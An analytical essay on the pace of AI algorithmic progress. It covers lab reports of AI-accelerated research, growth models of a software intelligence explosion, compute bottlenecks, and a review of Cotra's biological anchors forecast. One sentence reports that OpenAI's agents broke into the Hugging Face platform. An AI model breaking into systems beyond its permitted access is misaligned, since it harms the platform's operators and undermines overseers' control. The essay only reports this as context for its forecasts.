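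Google's leaders have since sounded more confident. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was behind the faster pace of model development. The October report and the November interview could both be right, because Google released more Gemini models in between. But Kavukcuoglu was discussing how Google caught up with its rivals, and he gave neither a measured speed-up nor an updated index, so the October figures deserve more weight until the company publishes newer ones.

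### OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) divides its evidence into research inputs, process, and outputs. The division is useful because nearly all the most striking numbers are about inputs and process.

AI agents' working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the overall rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

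OpenAI reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) points out that more compute became available at the same time, so agents may not account for all of the increase. More experiments also don't necessarily mean faster progress, for the same reason that more code doesn't.

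The most useful measure of output is the growth rate of OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's public estimate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 1.2 times as fast, and even this small difference could come from the choice of models or from how each organisation computes the index. So far, agents' working time has increased elevenfold with little or no visible change in the rate of progress.

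The slope may understate what the agents contributed. Research done in September may not show up in a model until the following year. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, and documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. Both would tend to hold capability scores down regardless of how productive researchers had become.

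OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which is a better question than how many times faster they work. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, then 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, a gain of about 1.7x. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's compute, which by the same reasoning implies a gain of about 1.4x. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents work at a different company, but these gains are far closer to METR's estimate of the effect of AI than to 12x.

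People still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers described working out ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights.

### Different companies or different measures

Put side by side, the three output measures look less contradictory than the companies' conclusions.

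| Company | Measure | Periods compared | Speed-up in capability | Implied software speed-up (50% share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AECI, including unreleased models | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9x (1.5x–2.8x) | 2.8x |
| Google DeepMind | Index of 92 tests | Before and after 1 April 2026 | 1.3x, not significant | 1.6x |
| OpenAI | Internal ECI against Epoch AI's public trend | Since August 2025 against since late 2024 | 1.2x | 1.3x |

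All three lines got steeper, but only Anthropic's steepened enough to rule out chance. The last column is well supported only for Anthropic, where METR checked the growth of training compute.

The baselines probably explain much of the difference. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a company that starts behind its rivals can double its pace just by catching up. The baseline for OpenAI's figure is the frontier trend since late 2024, a period when progress was already fast. Anthropic's speed-up might well have been smaller if METR had measured it against that trend.

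Public scores are consistent with this. If the frontier as a whole had doubled its pace in October 2025, from 14 points a year to 28, the best public model in September 2026 should have been about 13 points above Epoch AI's trend line. GPT-6 Astra was on the line. A 13-point gap is far larger than the usual error of about three points for a frontier model, so the public frontier did not double its pace over that year, though progress inside Anthropic may have been different.

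Some of the difference may still be real. Anthropic had not yet released its most recent models when METR finished, and a speed-up that began in mid-2026 would appear in internal scores months before released models. The companies may also differ in how well they turn AI assistance into better models. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor the number of agents at work measures this.

Forecasting when the frontier will reach some capability requires the frontier's rate of progress, but the 1.9x speed-up is for Anthropic only. Applying that figure to the whole field would probably count Anthropic's catching up as new progress. If the speed-up carries over to the frontier, models released from late 2026 on should score well above the trend of 14 points a year, and the gap should widen by about a point a month.

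## Why the rate might rise, hold steady or fall

Figures from inside the laboratories cover a year or two at most, so they are a weak guide to the rate of algorithmic progress over the next decade. Forecasters who look further ahead need a theory of what determines that rate. Most use one from the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model explains how growth can stay steady while the number of researchers keeps rising.

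### Steady progress from growing effort

Applied to AI, the model is

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the rate of algorithmic progress, A is algorithmic efficiency, and R is research input, which includes researchers' work and, in some versions, the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra research input raises the rate. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the rate. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the rate that the same research input produces. The constant c sets the scale.

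Growth in R pushes g up, and growth in A pushes it down. The two effects cancel when β × g equals λ × (growth of R), which gives

g = (λ/β) × growth of R

with both growth rates in OOM a year. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research: the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If g is above this steady value, ideas get harder faster than effort grows, and the rate falls back. If g is below it, the rate climbs.

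The model therefore predicts the straight line seen in the past if research effort grew by the same percentage every year while ideas got harder to find. The line will stay straight only if effort keeps growing at that pace. If effort stopped growing and β were 1, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same multiple.

The formula also lets us estimate r quickly, by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research input. Cunningham and colleagues take 3x a year for efficiency and about 3x for research input, since staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. That puts r at 1, but other plausible inputs give very different values.

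| Growth of research input | r if efficiency grew 3x a year | r if efficiency grew 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 2x a year | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 3x a year | 1.0 | 2.1 |

A higher estimate of past progress therefore means a higher r. Epoch AI's newsletter predicts that replacing 3x with 10x would raise the published estimates several-fold, but by this formula they would only about double. Even that may be too much, because the formula assumes a steady rate and the 10x may partly reflect a recent speedup. The 10x also includes gains from better data, so spending on data should count as research input too.

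Research input may have started to grow much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the agents' work counts towards R, r is lower than in the table, unless efficiency growth has sped up to match.

### If hiring slows

Suppose growth in research labour falls from 50% a year to 10% because companies run short of money or suitable people. Growth in R then drops from 0.176 OOM a year to 0.041, a little over a factor of four. Since r stays the same, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress in OOMs drops by the same factor, so a rate of 3x a year would become 1.3x.

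However, the rate would take a long time to reach its long-run level. With λ at 1, it would still be about 2.0x a year after two years, 1.6x after five and 1.4x after ten. The decline is gradual because the rate falls only as ideas get harder to find, which happens more slowly once progress slows. On a logarithmic plot, the line would bend gently downwards for more than a decade. The adjustment is much quicker when inputs grow fast. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the rate gets halfway to its new level in only months when compute grows as quickly as it has recently.

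### When AI does the research

Once AI systems do all the research, R no longer depends on hiring. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so the simplest assumption is that R is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

g = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each gain in efficiency raises the rate of further gains if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and lowers it if λ is smaller (r below 1).

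Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two cases with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips can run two researchers. In the first case, the next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. In the second case, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. However many doublings there are, they take no more than eight months in total. This implies infinite progress by then, so the model must break down somewhere. The returns to research are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

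Progress can still be fast while it is slowing. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with r above 1. It sets λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, averages from three areas of AI research, and starts with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The rate at first rises by about 0.6 OOM per year each year, and that increase keeps growing, so a forecast with a fixed curvature k would soon underestimate progress.

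The ratio r determines which way the line bends, but how sharply it bends also depends on the sizes of λ and β. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median r of 1.2 but assumes that adding labour speeds up research much less than proportionally, because researchers get in each other's way and compute for experiments stays fixed. At the paper's median values, each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the last, so the line after automation is nearly straight.

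In their median case, most of the speed-up comes at the moment of automation. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their equation turns this 900-fold increase in labour into only a 15-fold increase in the rate of software progress. They also consult surveys of AI researchers, allow for gains that weaker AI systems will already have found, and settle on a median of 8x with a range of 2x to 32x. In a forecast, this is a large rise in g with very little k. They estimate about a 60% chance that such AI would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

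### A feedback loop below the threshold

AI does only part of the research today, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort, so progress can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double researchers' productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though this figure has been increasing.

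At 9%, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by about 50%, and people and additional compute must supply the rest of the effort. The loop speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. If other research inputs kept growing at their old pace and training compute stayed fixed, the rate of algorithmic progress would settle at about 2.4 times its level without the loop.

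A feedback loop below the threshold for an explosion should raise the rate of progress to a new, steady level. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast is compatible with such a loop and doesn't by itself imply an explosion. But the 9% figure is based partly on researchers' own reports of their productivity, which probably overstate it.

### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. For three areas of AI research, the central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who publish in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

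Forethought collects Epoch AI's earlier estimates for other areas: 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Davidson and Houlden start from the image recognition estimate, which is the most relevant to modern AI, and make five adjustments to it.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
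| Better training also makes the AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer explore new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is just above the threshold, and small changes would put it below. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2, which is between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0. Their range for the final estimate is 0.4 to 3.6.

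The adjustment for fixed hardware has better support than the others. It multiplies r by 9/16, because the halving time for image recognition was nine months as compute grew and 16 months at a fixed accuracy. Forethought's halving times for language models, about 7 and 13 months, give nearly the same ratio. But almost all the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer, and without another invention of that size, the correction should be larger and r lower.

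The last adjustment matters in the longer run because no algorithm can get unlimited capability out of a fixed number of operations, so r must eventually reach zero. Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit lies 6 to 16 OOM of efficiency beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and they assume that r falls steadily on the way there. Under that assumption, even an explosive feedback loop would speed up for a while, then slow down and stop.

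Estimates also differ in what they include in R. When only AI labour grows and compute is fixed, the relevant figure is r multiplied by the weight of labour in research. According to Whitfill and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of about 0.95 for OpenAI and a weight for labour of about 0.67. Their product is 0.64, well below the threshold. Epoch AI reports that much of this work assumes progress of 3x a year. If this estimate does too, assuming 10x instead would double the 0.64 to about 1.3. The model can therefore predict either a fizzle or an explosion, depending on which estimate of past progress is used.

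A more basic objection is that a single number cannot describe a research workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's original GPT paper. It therefore separates efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from capability, which increases the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Chan and colleagues also doubt that more researchers can always make up for less talent. They think the feedback could therefore be stronger than the estimates imply, because making an AI more talented would add more than the supposedly equivalent number of extra copies.

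### Experiments need compute

AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. An automated workforce a thousand times larger would still have to share the same chips. Whether this prevents explosive progress depends on how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means extra labour can make up for scarce compute. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour is useless without more compute.

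*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest training runs, σ is about zero. The data on wages and research compute are too limited to show which model is right.

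The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought argues that efficiency gains reduce the compute an experiment needs, so if better algorithms made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if an experiment must use a fixed fraction of the compute in a frontier training run. Better algorithms make the frontier model more capable, but a fixed stock of chips still allows only the same number of experiments.

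Davidson and Houlden have a partial answer. If useful experiments must be near frontier scale, growth in compute has not let researchers run more of them, because frontier runs grew too. Progress happened anyway, so holding the stock of compute fixed would slow progress less than it seems.

Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict results in large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, as Forethought points out. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

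Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, thought having a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%. In an equation of this kind, that implies an exponent of about 0.22 on compute. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is 0.5, which would mean the same cut slows progress by about two-thirds. The interviews therefore suggest a weaker bottleneck than that assumption does. However, the researchers were imagining conditions they had never worked under, and a tenfold cut in compute is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour.

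AI researchers could also use scarce compute better. Forethought suggests they could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully, stop each one as soon as the result is clear, and work on prompting and other methods that need little training. These are plausible, but nobody knows how much compute they would save.

### Progress when compute slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only research input, the opposite of a pure labour model. The steady rate of algorithmic progress is then r times the growth rate of that compute. If compute growth fell from 4x a year to 2x, which is half as many orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress would eventually fall from 3.5x a year to about 1.9x.

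Slower growth in compute would therefore slow AI progress both by limiting training runs and by holding back the research that makes them more efficient. Since training compute and experimental compute have grown together, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of METR's time horizon. If research also depends on human labour, and hiring continues at OpenAI's recent pace, the reduction would be about 45%.

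They apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

The model assumes that more labour, human or automated, cannot speed up algorithmic progress by itself. That assumption rules out a software explosion, so the model can't be evidence against one. The supporting evidence is a comparison within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where time horizons rise smoothly with training compute, apart from some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. But the comparison is narrower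 than the conclusion, because it tests only how training compute affects capability, not whether compute drives the discovery of better algorithms.

Past trends can't show how much algorithmic progress depends on research labour and how much on compute, because the two grew together. Models in which only labour or only compute matters can both reproduce the same straight line, but their predictions differ sharply if one input grows without the other.

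Time horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024, which may not fit strict proportionality with compute. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, something else, such as reasoning training or help from AI, has been raising the rate.

### Gains that need larger training runs

Research depends on compute for more than experiments. Part of the measured progress came from using scale-dependent methods, such as the transformer, in larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that published estimates of r are too high because they credit this part to research effort. If training compute were fixed, researchers would have to keep finding new methods that work at the same scale. The newsletter's author suspects this is hard, since otherwise researchers would already have found more of them.

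He now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, even though his higher estimate of past progress would by itself make one more likely. He still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. One reason to doubt the argument against an explosion is that it may not apply to better data, which AI systems could perhaps keep improving without larger training runs.

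Forethought replies that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each increase in scale makes a new set of algorithms worth discovering, then progress at one scale doesn't reliably predict progress at the next. If developers reach training runs of 10^32 FLOP before AI automates research, the automated researchers could then find many methods that were useless at 10^27 FLOP and that nobody had looked for. Larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise, because a method that cuts compute use 100-fold is easy to notice even when poorly implemented.

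This reply weakens the case for a low r more than it supports a high one, because nobody knows how many methods remain to be found at larger scales. It also applies only if compute grows a great deal first. If a forecast assumes that compute will stop growing soon, the slowdown measured at fixed scale is still the better guide.

### Training time and uneven gains

Even with enough chips, training time would limit how quickly each generation of AI could build the next, because frontier runs can last three months or more. Forethought expects this to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use a factor of three to shorten the run, which would leave a factor of ten, rather than 30, to improve the model. They could also keep improving an existing model through post-training.

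AI may also speed up some parts of algorithmic research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Suppose two necessary stages of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them tenfold. Overall efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.8, and further improvements to that stage alone could never raise the total gain above 2x. The rate of progress would rise while that stage was improving and then fall back, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

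## How earlier forecasts of algorithmic progress turned out

Several forecasts made between 2020 and 2023 put algorithmic progress at 2x a year or less, which now looks too low. But *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that assumed a strong acceleration, has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast of transformative AI that became known as the "biological anchors" report. As Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, she treated compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She estimated how much compute training a transformative model would take with 2020 algorithms, and how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending would bring it within reach. She then calculated the chance that someone could train such a model in a given year as the chance that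 the compute needed would be less than the compute available.

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took six guesses about the compute needed from biology and gave each a weight.

| Hypothesis | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100x |
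| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000x |
| All brain activity over evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000x |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The three brain-sized networks differ in how long the model must work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Longer tasks require more compute for each training example.

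Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. She rounded the median to 2050.

### Why she slowed the rate down

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. She also used a 2013 study of six areas of computing, which her colleague Paul Christiano read as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a halving time of two to three and a half years, longer than Hernandez and Brown's.

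She argued that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so researchers can work directly on reducing the compute it needs. They could not do that for a transformative model because nobody had built one, so any reductions would have to be by-products of work on other problems. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, and its total compute requirement would halve only after progress on all of them. Finally, she thought that a requirement that was already low had less room to fall, so she gave the hypotheses that needed less compute slower rates of progress and lower ceilings on it.

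These arguments were reasonable, but Cotra acknowledged that they had little support. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster progress in machine translation, nearly 4x a year, which was much closer to later estimates for language models. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forecast from about the same time, also lists an eightfold reduction in compute over one year for a Go-playing system and a fivefold reduction over three months for a video-game-playing system. But each of these results compared only two systems, so Cotra had some reason to prefer the longer image series.

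### Splitting the error

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what happened. By his figures, she expected algorithms to improve by about 1.3x a year, but they improved by 3x. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. On a log scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest.

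Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year, or 0.114 orders of magnitude (OOM), which is 0.363 OOM a year below the later estimate of 3x (0.477 OOM). About 70% of that gap (0.251 OOM) came from her source, whose halving time of 16 months is equivalent to 0.226 OOM a year. The other 30% or so (0.112 OOM) came from her adjusting the source's rate downward.

The split depends on what the true rate was:

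| True rate | Share of error from the source | Share from Cotra's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x a year (Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction) | 46% | 54% |
| 3x a year | 69% | 31% |
| 10x a year (Epoch AI's best guess for recent software progress) | 87% | 13% |

Alexander blames the slow rate in Cotra's source on its low target, since most of the easy improvements at AlexNet's level had already been found. Erdil and Besiroglu did not fix one low target, and their halving time of nine months for image classifiers supports his explanation. Their result also suggests that the source's rate was too slow because of how it measured progress, rather than because it studied images. But Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months with a harder target, so the difficulty of the target can't be the whole explanation.

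### Crox's update of Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach by modeling how AI speeds up research as it automates more of the work. Alexander reports that this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox updated the model with newer data. The version he started from put full automation of the economy at around 2040.

Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x, using Epoch AI's figures of 4x to 5x for physical compute and 3x for algorithms. Crox also changed the estimate of how much AI could already do, assuming that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so a higher starting point leaves less to add before full automation. The compute needed for full automation, measured with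 2022 algorithms, fell from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute only | Late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

Alexander credits Epoch AI's growth figures for the move to 2030, but those figures alone move the model's forecast only to late 2034. The other half of the change comes from the 2.5% figure, which has much weaker support. Crox considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admits that the number is hard to support with data.

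To explain why algorithms had improved so fast, Crox kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for the returns to research and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year, which gives algorithmic progress of about 3x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Progress should then slow when inputs grow more slowly. In the central scenario, growth in compute falls from 4x a year to 2.5x by 2030, and algorithmic progress slows by half as much. The update therefore starts with faster algorithmic progress than Davidson's model, but the rate falls until AI does enough of the research to raise it again.

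### Why one table has 2.5x and the other 3.6x

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6x a year, while Crox, whose work Alexander draws on, gives 2.5x. Almost all of the difference is in physical compute. Davidson's settings imply software progress of about 1.24x a year, close to Alexander's 1.3x. Dividing out software progress leaves physical compute growing about 2.0x a year in Crox's version and 2.8x in Alexander's.

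Cheaper chips probably explain much of the gap. Crox's 2.5x is mostly growth in spending, about 1.9x a year, and chips improve only very slowly in that version of the model. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, which multiplies growth by about 1.3x a year. Combining that with Davidson's growth in spending and software gives 3.1x, which closes more than half of the gap on a log scale.

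The forecast of algorithmic progress was the largest single source of error in both Alexander's and Crox's figures. It accounts for 77% of the total error in Alexander's figures and 56% in Crox's. The shares differ because the two use different baselines.

### Was any of it missed curvature?

Most of the error in the first few years of Cotra's forecast came from assuming too low a rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that the rate had changed between 2012 and 2023, so algorithms were probably already improving at about 3x a year when Cotra wrote. A higher constant rate would have been enough to correct her forecast up to about 2023.

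Cotra's model assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow at a steady rate at first and then level off as it approached the ceilings in the table. It also assumed that growth in spending would slow after 2025. By a rough calculation, these slowdowns added about a decade to her forecast. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the target at about 12 orders of magnitude. At a constant 3.6x a year, effective compute would cover that distance in 22 years and reach the target in 2042, while Cotra's median was 2052.

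Most of the slowdown that Cotra assumed is still in the future, so it is too early to say that the assumption was wrong. But her ceilings on total savings by 2100 already look too low. Under four of her six hypotheses, the ceiling was either 100x or 1,000x. At 3x a year, savings since 2020 would have passed 100x in 2024 and reached about 1,000x in late 2026.

The ceilings also limit how much a faster rate of progress would change the forecast. Under the medium-task hypothesis, which had the most weight, a steady two-year halving time would reach the 1,000x ceiling by about 2040, while a rate of 3x a year would reach it by late 2026. The total saving in 2050 is the same in both cases, so correcting the rate but keeping the ceilings would raise the chance of early arrival but hardly change the later part of the forecast.

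Cotra's forecast may also have missed a real acceleration since 2024. If the faster rise in capability scores came from software, a middling estimate is that software progress went from 3x a year to about 17x a year in April 2024. Between mid-2020 and mid-2026, her forecast would then have fallen 2.2 orders of magnitude short because its starting rate was too low, and another 1.7 short because of the acceleration. The 1.7 figure is very uncertain and also includes post-training. In 2020 nobody could have measured an acceleration that began in 2024, so Cotra could at most have allowed for one.

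### Fixed numbers and moving ones

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety lab Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute single fixed values "rather than distributions that change over time".

A forecast that assumes a single rate of algorithmic progress can be improved in two ways. Using a range of constant rates would show how much the arrival date depends on the rate, and Alexander thinks this could have revealed that algorithmic progress was a crucial number. But each rate in that range is still constant, so allowing for acceleration requires a second change, which is to let the rate vary over time.

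Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low. He pointed out that transformers seemed to be improving faster than image classifiers, that her figure left out software for getting more from each chip, and that AI would increasingly help with research.

He was right about the direction, but his estimates were too low. His best guess was that efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or grow 1.5x to 1.7x a year, and even his aggressive estimate went no higher than 2x. The ranges he considered did not include 3x, so a better model alone would not have corrected the forecast.

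His best-guess median was 2036, 16 years before Cotra's. Algorithms were only part of the reason. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computing power, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much, and he gave less weight to the hypotheses that required the most compute. By December 2023 he considered even his aggressive version, with a median of 2032, too conservative.

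Cotra moved her own median AI timeline to 2040 in her August 2022 post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. A reader asked in the comments whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data reportedly suggested that it doubled every year.

### The objections of nostalgebraist and Yudkowsky

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. He argued that if computing power keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite requirement eventually becomes affordable. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seemed likely to arrive before Moore's law ends.

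Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the more important point. Cotra had put most of her work into the compute requirement, where the uncertainty was largest. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible biological anchor would barely change the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

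Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also disputed the rate of algorithmic progress, arguing that if better methods had cut the compute needed by only about 50x since before deep learning, the old methods should have been able to match the results of 2021 with 50 times the compute. That objection looks strong now, because it concerns first-time savings at the frontier, which an experiment that starts from AlexNet can't measure.

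Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He expected AI well before 2050 because he thought people would either succeed with current methods or find better ones, and Alexander accepts that this reasoning was basically sound.

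Alexander doesn't think a new approach has arrived. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend, probably too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. One commenter on his review argues that these models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs. Another commenter answers that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

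Alexander's view holds if reasoning was a one-off gain, since a tenfold saving is only one of the 12 orders of magnitude, worth about a year at recent growth rates. But the capability indices since 2024 suggest that reasoning raised the rate of algorithmic progress, in which case the view doesn't hold.

### Faster algorithms, later arrival

A forecast can use a more accurate rate of algorithmic progress than Cotra's and still do worse overall. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the median answers of about 30 superforecasters into Cotra's model.

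They expected the compute needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra's two to three and a half years, but with their numbers the model still gave a median of about 2090. They expected compute to get cheaper much more slowly than she did, and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years rather than her 2.5 years. They forecast that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that training costs had already passed that figure by 2023.

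Hadshar tested how much the algorithmic rate mattered by lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, in line with Cotra's own adjustment. The results hardly changed. The calculation kept Cotra's ceilings on total algorithmic progress, and with a ceiling of 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, a faster rate makes little difference over 75 years. The test therefore shows only that the rate matters little when a model limits the total so tightly, not that algorithmic progress is unimportant.

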